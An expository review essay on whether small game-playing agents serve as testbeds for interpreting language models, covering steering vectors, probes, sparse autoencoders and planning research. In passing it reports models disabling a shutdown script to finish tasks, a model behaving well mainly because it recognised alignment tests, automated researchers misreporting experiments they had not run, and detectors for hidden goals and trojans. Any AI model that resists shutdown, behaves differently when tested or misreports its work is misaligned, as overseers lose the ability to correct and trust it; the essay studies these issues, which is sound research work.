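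Chess networks are better suited to studying planning than goals. The rules define a win, and researchers know that training rewarded nothing else. Schut and colleagues distinguish winning, the terminal goal in every position, from instrumental goals such as capturing a certain piece or controlling more of the board. The concept directions in their work may represent instrumental goals. But neither they nor the researchers who studied Leela identified a representation of winning that they could replace with another objective, as Turner's team tried to do with the cheese.

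AlphaZero has different goals from human players. It sometimes chooses a slow win where a grandmaster would simplify the position to finish the game. Schut and colleagues attribute this to its training, which didn't penalize longer games. That explanation comes from reading the training objective and watching the games, and doesn't require analyzing the network's activations.

The forgotten puzzles come closer to a conflict over goals, since an observer who saw Leela decline a winning sacrifice might conclude that it had learned to value safety above winning. In 97% of these puzzles, though, the network's value output rated the position after the correct move higher than the position after the move Leela chose. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the training search on the same puzzles, it placed an average of 93.1% of its visits on the correct move. The policy therefore conflicted with both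 the value function and the training target, much as the CoinRun agent's policy conflicted with its value estimate when the agent ran through the wall. Sandmann and colleagues think that a preference for safe moves, sensible in most games, had carried over to rare positions where it was wrong. On their account the preference is a habit, and the experimental results can be explained without a separate goal of staying safe.

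## Do findings from small agents carry over to language models?

The researchers who studied Leela borrowed several tools from work on language models, including activation patching and the logit lens. The testbed argument needs something useful to transfer in the other direction, from games to language models. This could be a method, such as a recipe for a steering vector, a concept, such as a definition of planning that an experiment can test, or a mechanism, if the same computation occurs in both kinds of network. It also matters whether work on games led researchers to a later result, because a resemblance noticed only afterwards may be interesting but did not save them any work.

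### Steering vectors

The best candidate for a transferred method is the steering vector. In the maze, Turner's team had subtracted the network's activations without cheese from its activations with cheese, and used the difference to change where the mouse went. They then tried the same arithmetic on GPT-2-XL, a language model with 1.5 billion weights. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, replaced the two mazes with two prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and changed the model's activations $h$ at one layer to

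$$h' = h + c\,(h_+ - h_-),$$

where $h_+$ and $h_-$ are the activations for the two prompts at that layer and $c$ sets the strength. Given the words "I hate you because", the ordinary model continued with an insult and the steered model with a compliment.

Adding a vector for weddings at the best layer raised the share of the model's continuations with wedding-related words from about 2% to over 90%. Steering had a smaller effect on a standard toxicity test, lowering one model's score from 0.134 to 0.112, and it made that model's writing less fluent. The team also spent an hour looking for a vector that would make GPT-2-XL write in French but didn't find one.

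Here the work on a small agent did lead to the language-model result. Three of the paper's seven authors had studied the maze network, and the paper cites the maze study as one reason to expect the middle layers to work best. But other researchers were working on similar ideas. Turner and colleagues list a 2020 method that used a classifier to change a language model's activations and a 2022 method that found steering vectors by optimization. Another group independently developed a similar technique in 2023 to make a model more truthful. The maze experiments may have led Turner's team to a version that needs only two prompts and no optimization, but language-model researchers would probably have found it soon anyway.

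The method carried over to language models, but it didn't settle whether the vectors change a model's goals, which the maze experiments had also left open. Turner had called the activation differences in the maze experiments "motivational vectors", though subtracting the cheese vector may simply have stopped the mouse from seeing the cheese. A vector that makes GPT-2-XL write about weddings clearly changes the topic, but this doesn't show that it changes a goal.

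Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues, in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, made the method less dependent on a single pair of prompts. Their team, which included Turner, averaged the difference over many pairs of examples:

$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i, \qquad d_i = h_i^+ - h_i^-.$$

*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* computes a vector $v$ by averaging the difference in activations between paired examples. In each pair, one example shows a behaviour, such as making up a fact, and the other doesn't. The paper reports that adding $v$ to Llama 2 Chat's activations, or subtracting it, at every position after the user's prompt gave precise control over how strongly the model showed the behaviour.

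Later tests were less favourable. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) reviews several, including a 2024 study by Tan and colleagues. A vector that works on average may do nothing for some inputs and have the opposite effect on others. Some behaviours can't be steered at all, and a vector may stop working when the prompt changes. Braun looked for the cause using Llama 2 and 36 sets of two-choice questions about a model's behaviour and personality. Steering was more reliable when the separate differences $d_i$ pointed in similar directions, and when $v$ clearly separated the activations for the two kinds of answer. Braun concluded that steering is unreliable when no single direction approximates the behaviour well.

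The maze is a simple illustration of this problem. Cheese in distant squares changes different parts of the network's map, which is probably why the cheese vector did not transfer between those squares. An average over many mazes would represent none of them well. But the resemblance is seen in hindsight, and Braun found the explanation by studying a language model.

Llama 2 dates from 2023, and a newer study found that steering worked consistently on a narrower task. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) used the technique from the GPT-2-XL work to change rhymes in 23 open models. Except in the models that rhymed worst, steering produced the target rhyme about as often as the unsteered model rhymed correctly. A rhyme is a much easier target than a personality trait, because researchers know which word it depends on and can check the result automatically.

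### Testing methods against a known board

Small networks can also give researchers known answers to check their findings against. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from the board game Othello, in which players place black and white discs and turn over each other's. They didn't give the network a board or the rules, and trained it only to predict a legal next move. It is closer to a small language model trained on Othello moves instead of text. It isn't an agent, because it never received a reward for winning.

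Li and colleagues could recover the board from the network's activations, but only with nonlinear probes. Their linear probes, trained to classify discs as black or white, did badly. In 2023 Nanda and two colleagues found that the network instead represented each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, and linear probes trained with those labels worked. When they added a probe's direction to the activations, the network predicted moves as if a disc belonged to the other player. A researcher who had tried only the black and white labels might have concluded that the network had no linear representation of the board.

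Othello-GPT became one of many pieces of evidence that networks represent concepts as directions, which is also the assumption behind steering vectors. Researchers still use Othello-GPT. *From States to Dynamics* (2026), for example, is about detecting rule violations in it.

*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen et al., 2024) used board games to score sparse autoencoders. Researchers usually judge an autoencoder by how accurately it reproduces a network's activations and how few features it uses at once. Neither measure shows whether the features mean anything. In networks trained on chess and Othello moves, Karvonen and colleagues could compare the features with facts about the board, such as "there is a knight on f3".

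They also used the games to develop a new way of training autoencoders. An autoencoder converts activations $x$ into feature strengths $f_i$ and then into an approximation $\hat{x}$, and training tries to minimize

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|^p.$$

With the usual choice, $p = 1$, the penalty grows with a feature's strength, so training makes useful features weaker than they should be. As $p$ falls towards 0, the penalty gets closer to a count of active features, but training gets harder. The researchers therefore started at $p = 1$ and gradually lowered it. This improved scores on both the usual and the new measures, but the autoencoders still did worse than linear probes trained on the facts about the board.

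In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar shortfall on the practical task of detecting harmful requests to a language model, including kinds not found in the training data. Probes that used a sparse autoencoder's features did worse than ordinary linear probes, and training autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team then made basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, some months before it announced its wider move to practical problems.

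There was an early hint of this in the board games, where ordinary probes had already beaten autoencoders. But those results couldn't settle whether autoencoders were worth using. If researchers already have labels, whether for knights or for harmful requests, a probe is the obvious tool. Autoencoders are meant to find features that nobody has thought to label, and a test based on a list of known facts doesn't count those.

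Karvonen and other researchers later released SAEBench, which tests sparse autoencoders directly on language models. They found that gains on the usual measures did not reliably improve practical performance. The practice of scoring a method against useful tasks or known answers therefore carried over, but researchers still had to do the scoring on language models. Researchers have since kept using relatives of the sparse autoencoder for discovery, but have replaced them with methods that need less compute where they know what to look for. Recent work on planning uses both kinds of method.

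### Do language models plan ahead?

A rhyming couplet is a convenient test of planning because the second line has to end in a rhyme. A model could improvise, choosing the rhyme only when it reaches the end of the line, or it could choose the rhyme first and write the line to fit. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes planning from improvisation by requiring that an internal representation of the later word be active early and influence the words leading up to it.

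The best-known evidence comes from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They used a transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder and imitates part of a model's computation with a few active features at a time. They found features for "rabbit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When they suppressed these features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", which also changed the words before the rhyme. They could also make the model end the line with "green", which doesn't rhyme, by injecting a direction for that word.

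This is the same kind of evidence as in Sokoban, where researchers read a plan from the network and then changed it. But the Sokoban researchers tested their edits on hundreds of levels, and one team compared them with random edits. Maar and colleagues point out that the Haiku result relies on a few persuasive examples from a closed model, so outsiders can't reproduce it. The plan is also much simpler, just one word at the end of the next line. Suppressing "rabbit" produced "habit", which is evidence of a plan, but not of search, because nobody showed that the model had compared how the two lines would turn out.

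Three studies published in 2026 tested open models and reached different conclusions about how much these models plan. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets a strict, two-part standard for planning. A representation must cause the model both to produce a particular word later (forward planning) and to write something that prepares for that word (backward planning). The paper's simplest test uses the unfinished sentence "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model must already represent "accountant" to choose "an" over "a".

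Researchers tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. The two smallest always chose "a", while the largest chose "an" in over 80% of the cases that needed it. When the researchers set the features for the planned word to zero, models that had correctly chosen "an" did so less often. Where a model had failed to choose "an", multiplying those features by five made it do so much more often. Boosting random features did not help.

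The same models did less well on couplets. When Hanna and Ameisen steered them by changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the largest models switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases. Without steering, they rhymed correctly about 60% of the time. But the line that a steered model wrote was no better at leading up to the new rhyme than the line it would have written without steering. The models had information about the rhyme in advance but made little use of it before the end of the line.

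Maar and colleagues, by contrast, called this kind of planning universal, and found it in models with as few as a billion weights, including Qwen-3 models. They removed the last word from the second line of a couplet and asked the model to fill the gap without seeing the first line. If the model had written "And stood for years, enduring every" to prepare for "trick", it should supply "trick" or a similar word unusually often. Every model produced words with the original rhyme more often than chance. When the researchers steered a model towards a different rhyme, the lines it wrote led to that rhyme about as often as unsteered lines led to theirs.

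The two results may be compatible, because the models may often plan a phrase but seldom a whole line. The gap-filling test can succeed even if a model prepares only the last few words, as in "bathed in a golden light". In one model that Maar and colleagues examined closely, two attention heads carried much of the rhyme's influence, usually towards the end of the line. Hanna and Ameisen also found features in their larger models that seemed to prepare short phrases such as "in the night".

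In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained linear probes on models from three families, the largest with 70 billion weights, to find where the information about the rhyme is. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break predicted the coming rhyme word much better than a probe at the next position. They then replaced the activations at the line break with those from a couplet with a different rhyme. This switched the rhyme in up to 63% of samples in Gemma-3-27B but had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B. Those two models kept relying on the last word of the first line and did not use the information at the line break. The interventions used only five pairs of prompts, and at the best layer the success rate ranged from 40% to 90% between pairs.

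Sokoban researchers had found the same gap between what probes detect and what edits change, but language-model researchers didn't need the Sokoban work to learn about it. Hanna and Ameisen cite Ravichander and colleagues on this point. Research on games did somewhat influence the search for planning in language models. Ma and Rui name the studies of AlphaZero, Othello-GPT and Leela as motivation, and Maar's team used a steering technique that researchers had first used on the maze agent and then on GPT-2-XL.

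Anthropic published another test in July 2026. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a refinement of the logit lens. At each layer $\ell$, the researchers calculated how a small change to the activations $h_{\ell,t}$ at position $t$ would change the final layer's activations at that position and later ones, and averaged this over a thousand texts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t.$$

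Multiplying activations by $J_\ell$ and converting the result into word scores gives a list of words that those activations tend to make the model output, now or later. The researchers could then swap one word's direction for another's.

In one couplet, Claude completed "The soldier marched into the night" with "Prepared to face the coming fight". The lens had already shown "fight" at the start of the second line. When the researchers replaced the direction for "fight" with the one for "light", the ending changed from "coming fight" to "morning light". This is good evidence that the planned word affects an earlier one. But it's a single example, and the reported change is to the word just before the rhyme, so it is consistent with models planning short phrases.

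The paper's larger experiments test reasoning. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers "8" without mentioning a spider. Swapping the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer to "6". Across 50 prompts like this, with randomly chosen replacements, the swap produced the appropriate new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. So researchers can now read and change unspoken steps in large commercial models with measured success rates. However, the method came from language-model research, and these experiments involved unspoken facts rather than plans.

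The evidence that specific mechanisms carry over is weakest. Nobody has found a counterpart to the Sokoban network's plan extension kernels in a language model, or shown that a language model's plans compete as the Sokoban network's alternative routes for a box do. Five attention heads in Gemma-3-27B move information about the rhyme to the line break, much as one head in Leela moves information from the square of a future move to the square of the present one. But attention heads move information between positions in any transformer, so this similarity is weak evidence of a shared planning mechanism.

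### Obstacles to transfer

One obstacle is that a Sokoban network's memory has the same layout as the board, so researchers knew where to look for each part of a plan. When a language model repairs a program, no such layout shows them where to look for a step like "run the tests after changing this function". The rhyme studies largely avoid this problem because a rhyme has to come at the end of the line, which makes the line break an obvious place to look, but few practical tasks have such an obvious place.

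Another difference is that games usually have a single, simple reward. Researchers could say that the CoinRun agent was pursuing the wrong goal because they knew that only the coin earned a reward. A frontier language model is trained to predict text, to give answers that people rate highly and to pass many kinds of automatic check, so there may be no single intended goal to compare with what researchers find inside it.

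Most of the small agents also learned from reward without first learning from human text. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that this could affect planning in particular. When a model learns to predict text, the training text supplies the correct earlier words even if the model would have got them wrong. A model that fails to prepare for "accountant" still sees "an" before it has to predict the next word. In reinforcement learning, a model has to continue from its own mistakes, which may make planning more useful. If so, Sokoban agents could be a better guide to language models trained by reinforcement learning than to those trained only on text. Nobody has shown this yet. Maar and colleagues found more planning in models further trained to follow instructions, but such training isn't only reinforcement learning.

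Finally, a language model can write the steps of its plan into its text and read them back, whereas the Sokoban agent had to keep everything in its activations. *Global Workspace* suppressed the strongest word directions in Sonnet 4.5's activations and found that its score on arithmetic problems fell much less when it wrote out its working than when it answered directly. A method that looks for plans only in activations could therefore miss most of a plan. Reading only the text isn't enough either, because models sometimes write reasoning that merely justifies an answer they were already going to give.

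### How could researchers test transfer directly?

So far, most of the evidence comes from comparing studies that had different aims. In a direct test, researchers would finalize the method on a small agent before anyone tried it on a language model.

Researchers could start with the Sokoban experiment in which every training target is next to a wall. They would train a small agent from scratch on those levels, and use reinforcement learning to train an open language model on the same levels written as text. Either might learn to push boxes onto targets, or merely to squares beside walls. One team would first study only the small agent and write down which probes to train, how to choose a layer, and how strongly to edit the activations. It would then apply the same procedure to the language model, changing only what was needed to match squares to words. Before testing either network on levels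 with targets away from walls, the team would predict where the network would push the boxes and which edits would redirect it.

A second team would have the same total time and computing power but would work only on the language model. Without this comparison, a successful prediction would show that the method carried over but not that starting with the small agent had saved any effort. The researchers should also try random edits, and test the language model before its reinforcement learning to see what it had already learned from text. They would need to run the model with and without written reasoning.

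The two teams would then have to repeat the test on something other than a board game, such as programming tasks. During training, the error might always be in the most recently edited file, so that a model could earn full reward either by finding errors or by changing the newest file. The teams would predict what the model would do when the error was in another file. If the team that began with Sokoban predicted better, that would strongly support using small agents as testbeds. If its method worked on Sokoban levels written as text but failed on programs, the method probably depended on the board. If the other team did better on both tests, studying the small agent would have been a poor use of time, at least for this purpose.

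No known study has made this comparison. The Sokoban half would take fairly little work because FAR.AI has released its trained network, and the language model would not have to be a frontier one.

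## Does ease of study lead researchers to the wrong systems?

Since nobody has run that comparison, much of the case against small agents rests on an argument about why researchers chose them. The streetlight effect takes its name from an old joke about a man who looks for his keys under a streetlight, although he dropped them elsewhere, because the light is better there. Applied to small agents, the streetlight objection has three premises:

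1. Researchers study small agents because they are easy to study.
2. The systems that matter lack whatever makes small agents easy to study.
3. The same effort would achieve more if researchers spent it on something else.

If researchers would achieve more by studying other systems, that alone is a reason to switch. The claims about ease of study explain how they could have missed this.

Researchers have been open about choosing easy systems. Taufeeque and colleagues gave three reasons for using Sokoban in their slides: it is still a benchmark for planning algorithms, the trained network showed signs of planning, and the network was small. The CoinRun group cut the number of convolutional layers in its network, and Bloom chose his training settings, both partly to make the networks easier to interpret. Choosing a system partly for its ease is a mistake when the system lacks what researchers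 want to study, but Garriga-Alonso wanted a network that plans, and training on Sokoban produced one.

The answer depends largely on whether larger systems lack the features that make small agents convenient to study. Language models lack some of them, since their activations aren't laid out like a game board and they have far too many weights for anyone to inspect one by one. But programming tasks with automatic tests offer some of a game's conveniences, such as an exactly known reward. Findings from small agents also have a mixed record of transferring to language models. The steering-vector technique carried over from a maze agent, but no specific planning mechanism is known to have done so.

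The evidence on whether the effort could be better used is the weakest. It consists mostly of judgements by experienced researchers, many of them about interpretability in general.

### What were the critics criticizing?

Stephen Casper, then a doctoral student at MIT, developed the complaint about toy problems most fully. In 2022 he, Räuker and others surveyed more than 300 works on the internals of neural networks and noted how often researchers presented hand-picked results. He followed the survey in early 2023 with a series of posts, the *Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*.

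Casper argued that people use neural networks for problems nobody knows how to solve with an ordinary program. If researchers can easily guess what program a network has learned, they have picked a problem that didn't need a neural network. Their success at interpreting it is then weak evidence that the same approach would work where nobody can guess the answer. He also complained that researchers rarely explained why they had picked a task, so they might have tried several and published the one that worked.

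His examples were curve detectors in an image network, induction heads, GPT-2's handling of a task about names, and a small transformer that did modular addition. None was an agent trained by reinforcement learning, so his target was mechanistic interpretability in general.

The argument fits some small agents better than others. It fits the maze network that filled dead ends, because Garriga-Alonso could recognize a known method from pictures of its output. It fits the Sokoban network less well, because researchers tested for the kinds of search they expected, didn't find them, and discovered the competition between routes only later, by inspecting the weights. Casper's complaint that explanations take too much expert labour, however, fits the Sokoban work very well.

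Casper thought the field needed exploratory work on toy models, as long as it didn't take up most of the effort. He set two challenges in which researchers had to recover the rule he had used to label a tiny network's training data. One network was an image classifier, and the other was a one-layer transformer that sorted pairs of numbers into two classes. *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* reports that researchers solved both, though Casper had reservations about the second, where they explained how the model worked without finding his rule. Unlike in most toy problems, someone else had chosen and hidden the answer, so the solvers couldn't pick a convenient case.

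He also wanted benchmarks that would show whether a tool was useful. In an interview with Filan (2023), he discussed one he had helped develop, which tests whether interpretability tools can find trojans, or hidden triggers planted in a network. *MIB*, a later benchmark, compares how precisely methods locate the parts of a network that carry out a task or represent a concept. The complaint that benchmarks were missing is therefore less fair now than it was in 2023.

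Charbel-Raphaël (2023) made a broader attack in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, which covers work on models like GPT and expressly excludes the interpretability of small models. He argued that other methods would probably achieve each proposed goal of interpretability better, and that researchers usually explain a phenomenon only after someone has noticed it in a network's behaviour. He also doubted that anyone could make a model safe by listing its features and looking for dangerous ones, because a feature that responds to guns, for instance, might belong to a dangerous system or to one that is good at spotting danger.

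He came closest to the streetlight objection when he wrote, about transformers, that researchers had studied induction heads because they were easy to study. He called the technique from the maze-agent work promising, because someone who could find and change a system's goal wouldn't have to reverse-engineer the rest of it. But he didn't see how anyone could use steering vectors reliably against deception. His post therefore gives little support to a case against small agents, although his point about explaining things afterwards does apply to CoinRun, where researchers discovered the agent's mistake by moving the coin.

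Charbel-Raphaël also thought that too many newcomers were choosing interpretability. At the end of one training programme in June 2023, 14 of the 16 research projects were about it. Richard Ngo, who strongly disagreed with most of the post, conceded that people were probably giving interpretability too much weight. But he thought it was a mistake to demand a practical justification in advance, and asked how Galileo could have justified astronomy that way. Abram Demski replied that if existing work is unimpressive, researchers can do better work. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind had become less excited about tracing circuits for algorithmic tasks by hand. He preferred practical tasks, partly because researchers will fail at them if they don't understand what is going on. None of these replies was specifically about game-playing agents.

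### Do language-model researchers choose easy cases too?

Nobody can explain everything a large language model does, so researchers have to pick a behaviour to study, and they can pick an easy one. In Casper's example, GPT-2 is given a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a bottle of milk to someone, and it predicts "Mary". Researchers traced this prediction to a circuit that finds the names, removes any that occur twice and outputs the one that is left.

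Casper then tried a sentence in which Alice reminds Bob that it is Charlie's birthday and that Charlie wants roller skates, and Bob gives the skates to someone. Bob and Charlie are both named twice, so the circuit's rule would give "Alice". The model correctly predicted "Charlie". The researchers had therefore explained how the model handles one sentence pattern, but not how it identifies recipients in general. This version of GPT-2 has about a hundred times as many weights as the Sokoban network, but the task was much simpler than Sokoban.

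Nanda described another case in a July 2025 interview with Wiblin. Researchers had edited a language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When asked how to get to the tower, the model gave directions to Rome, so the edit seemed to have replaced a stored fact. Later work suggested that it had merely added a much stronger one. If a prompt mentioned the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the edited model might answer "Rome". The first questions had been too closely related to the edit to reveal this.

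These examples weaken the objection as a complaint specifically about small agents, but they don't refute it. A researcher who picks an easy behaviour in a language model is at least studying the right kind of system, and may later use the same tools on a harder behaviour in the same model. But after explaining a maze agent, a researcher still has to show that the tools work on a harder behaviour and also on a very different network.

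### What do small networks offer in return?

One reply is that a small network may be the only kind that anyone can explain completely. The CoinRun group had made exhaustiveness one of its criteria, and Ryan Greenblatt described what it would require in the discussion of Charbel-Raphaël's post. He thought mechanistic interpretability probably had to succeed very ambitiously to be useful. By his standard, researchers should nearly always be able to explain a randomly chosen part of the network in enough detail to account for 90% of the optimization that training had put into it. The explanations he had seen covered heavily selected parts, and still typically performed worse than much smaller models would.

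He also guessed that a full explanation could be at most about 1,000 times shorter than the model. If one counts a bit for each weight and 10 bits for each word, as his figures imply, a model with $N$ weights needs at least

$$\frac{N}{1000 \times 10}$$

words. For a trillion weights that is 100 million words, or about 200,000 pages. For the Sokoban network it is 129 words. No one should take the second figure seriously as a target, but it shows how differently the two tasks scale. A complete account of the Sokoban network could plausibly fit in a paper that one person can read and check.

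That account doesn't exist yet. Researchers could interpret 75 of the network's 96 channels, or about 78%, and their labels only partly predict what the channels do. This is still far from Greenblatt's standard.

An incomplete explanation of a small network can also help researchers estimate how much the unexplained part matters. Nanda's team suspects that networks have some legible structure that drives most of their behaviour, plus a long tail of messy rules of thumb. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team reports little progress on the tail and is content with strategies that leave it unexplained. Researchers measured something like this tail in a Sokoban-playing network, which solved 10.5% fewer medium levels when they erased the memory of every channel outside the main planning mechanism. It is unknown whether the tail matters more or less in a language model.

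Small networks also take little computing power to train and study, which suits academic groups and students. Each month, Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles* series provides a small trained network and a notebook of starter code for readers to use in working out the algorithm the network has learned. These networks aren't game-playing agents, but a CoinRun agent takes only about a day to train on one graphics processor. One of the follow-up studies of the maze agent was a student project, and the Heist study was a master's thesis.

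This advantage has shrunk because outsiders can now study capable language models too. Nanda told Wiblin about models that sometimes disabled a shutdown script to finish a set of maths problems. His team investigated by reading the model's written reasoning and changing the prompt. Once the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority, the models stopped disabling the script. He pointed out that anyone could do this kind of work on an open model such as R1, without a large laboratory. Small agents are still much cheaper when a researcher needs to train the network many times, say with 20 different rewards, but they don't save much labour, which was the main expense in the Sokoban research.

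Another reason to study small agents is that few researchers do. In 2022 Nanda knew of only two main attempts to reverse-engineer agents, whereas by 2025 a few hundred people were working on mechanistic interpretability, mostly on language models. Suppose, for illustration, that $n$ researchers in an area produce a total value of $w \ln n$, where $w$ is the area's importance. One more researcher then adds about $w/n$. If 300 people worked on language models and 10 on small agents, a newcomer would add more by working on agents, unless that work was less than a thirtieth as important.

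That result depends heavily on the assumption that returns diminish in this way. An area may also be neglected because people tried it and found little. If nothing learned from agents applies to other systems, $w$ is close to zero however few people study agents. Neglect is a stronger argument for doing a small amount of research on agents than for moving much of the field back to them.

### What strategies did research groups adopt in 2025 and 2026?

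Casper, Nanda and Garriga-Alonso all co-wrote the 2025 review with Sharkey and others, so the people in this dispute don't belong to separate camps. But by the end of that year, several researchers had published statements about where research effort should go.

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind recommends starting in settings that resemble important aspects of future systems, such as models that reason in text and real cases of deception by deployed models. It leaves out toy models, tiny language models such as the smallest GPT-2, and model organisms built by researchers, because someone studying them could easily end up explaining quirks that don't generalize. The team thinks projects on these systems can be great but holds them to a higher standard. It doesn't list game-playing agents among the systems it leaves out, but the same reasoning would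 seem to apply to them.

The main example from Nanda's team is the best available evidence that effort on frontier models is worthwhile. In Anthropic's alignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, apparently because the model had become much better at recognizing tests. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. Nanda's team notes that the vector might also have contained something related to misalignment, in which case subtracting it would itself have caused some of the bad behaviour, but doubts that this happened. Researchers could not have learned this about Sonnet 4.5 by studying a maze-solving agent. But the technique is related to the cheese vector, so the example is also mild evidence that work on a small agent can contribute to a useful method.

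The team also recommends proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks on today's models that stand in for the real goal. These have their own streetlight problem, because researchers may prefer the goals that are easiest to measure. The team gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, which would do very well on a test made of such admissions but fail against strategic deception. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* similarly argues that interpretability takes more resources than methods that only look at behaviour. If researchers judge both by the same metric, the work that survives will be the work that scores best on it, which may not be the work that produces understanding.

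Nanda and his colleagues accept that undirected basic science might produce the most important discoveries, and they want some of the field to pursue it, but they think there is already too much of it because many researchers enjoy it most. They also expect the first truly dangerous systems to look fairly similar to current language models, at least if those systems arrive soon. If developers instead built advanced systems trained from scratch by reinforcement learning, a small agent would be a closer model of them than today's chatbots are. Charbel-Raphaël thought such systems would be much harder to align than chatbots trained on human text. Nanda's team would reply that it is hard to know in advance which findings would carry over to a very different system.

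Leo Gao of OpenAI argued for ambitious interpretability at about the same time. He and his colleagues had recently trained small transformers in which most of the weights were zero, to make their circuits easier to trace. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, published work in 2026 on fully explaining very small networks. Both groups still pursue the complete explanations that Nanda's team has given up on, and both use small networks to do it. But researchers who want complete explanations don't have to study agents. A small transformer or a network trained on a simple algorithmic task may be a better place to find out whether complete explanation is possible at all, because it has no environment to complicate the analysis. Studying an agent is worth the extra trouble only for researchers who want to learn about goals or plans.

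### Would automated research change the balance?

If explaining a small agent mainly takes expert labour, AI systems that do the work could change whether it is worthwhile. Casper argued in 2023 that automating the search for hypotheses was the only kind of mechanistic interpretability that the AI safety community should prioritize, because people could not produce enough good hypotheses about large networks by hand. Tan (2025), in *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, called the field a "dream problem" for automated researchers because they can run most of the experiments on a computer and test a claim by changing the network and observing the effect.

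General-purpose coding assistants could already carry out such experiments when asked. According to Tan, the difficulty in 2025 was knowing whether to trust the results. He and his colleagues built a system to check them. It checks whether the code matches the plan, whether another system can reproduce the findings, and whether the findings help predict what happens in new cases. In some of the research it checked, the automated researcher reported disabling parts of a network when its code had not done so. Another supposed validation only checked whether a component was on the list the automated researcher had started with. Tan acknowledged that nobody yet knows how to evaluate the checking system itself.

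Small networks that people have already explained can be used to test automated researchers, whether or not their mechanisms resemble those of a language model. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest their Sokoban network as a test case for automation. The test would be demanding, because an automated researcher would have to discover that some channels represent future pushes, and predict that the plan will run through a wall if someone reverses the negative values there. A person can check both claims in minutes. Tan adds that interpretability could be used to test for sabotage by automated researchers. A known answer would help with this too, because a system that left out an important finding would score lower.

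The exam is flawed because its answers are in published papers that a language model may have read during training. Retraining the network with a different random seed wouldn't help much, because four such networks turned out to have similar mechanisms. Researchers would need an unpublished game or, as in Casper's challenges, a rule they had hidden themselves. They would also need some questions whose answers nobody knows, and the 21 unexplained Sokoban channels could supply a few.

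Automation could also remove a reason for studying small agents. If AI systems can do years of expert work on a large network in a few days, researchers have less need to settle for a small one. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Anthropic, August 2026) studied language models directly. A group with capable automated researchers and access to a frontier model might reasonably spend a few weeks on a small network to find out how often its automated researchers are wrong, then devote nearly all of its computing power to the frontier model.

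## Do small agents give early warning or false reassurance?

Even a group that puts nearly all its computing power into frontier models has to decide how much to trust results from small agents. A result might concern a danger, such as goal misgeneralization, or a detector, meaning any method that is supposed to reveal an unintended goal. How far either kind of result applies to larger systems depends on whether it was positive or negative.

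### What can a result on a small agent show?

Seeing a danger in a small agent proves that it can happen. jbkjr and Langosco published their experiments with moved coins partly for this reason. Alignment researchers had been discussing the problem since 2019 without a demonstration, and the team hoped to convince machine learning researchers outside that community that it was real. They wanted an example for inner alignment like the one CoastRunners had provided for outer alignment. In that boat-racing game, an agent went in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. One clear case is enough to refute the claim that a correct reward guarantees a correct goal, but a case from a simple game doesn't show how often this happens elsewhere.

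Failing to find a danger in a small agent is much weaker evidence than finding one. If an agent makes no mistakes on 1,000 randomly chosen levels, its failure rate on levels of that kind is probably below 0.3%, because an agent with a higher rate would pass all 1,000 less than 5% of the time. This bound doesn't apply to other kinds of levels. For example, an agent that always runs right would pass any number of levels with the coin at the right-hand end, but could fail if the coin were elsewhere. A larger system also has more ways to fail. It might behave well only during tests, which a maze agent can't do because it can't detect that it is being tested.

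Six days after release, OpenAI added a warning to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. Finding no failures in a maze agent therefore can't establish that Astra is reliable, because even finding none in Astra itself would not be enough.

When a detector fails on a small agent, the cause determines whether it would also fail on a larger model. Attribution could not separate the coin from the wall in CoinRun levels where they always appeared together. That problem comes from the data, so it would arise in a network of any size. Other failures may be specific to the small agent. The sparse autoencoders trained on the Heist agent did not produce a separate feature for each key, but related tools have found features for particular words in language models. Methods that require a model to write or answer questions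 can't be tried on a maze agent at all. A failure on a small agent is therefore a good reason to distrust a detector until someone explains the failure, but not always a reason to abandon it.

A detector's success on a small agent is harder to extend to language models, because the detector may rely on something that only the small agent has, such as a memory laid out like the game board. Even a detector that works on one language model can fail on a closely related one, as happened in the audits described below. Results from small agents have a mixed record of transfer, so a researcher can't assume that a detector will keep working.

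### How much should a clean reading reassure anyone?

An example with invented numbers shows how this uncertainty affects a safety check. Suppose 10% of models of some kind have a hidden goal. On small agents, a detector catches 95% of hidden goals and falsely flags 5% of agents without one. Researchers run the detector on a language model and it finds nothing.

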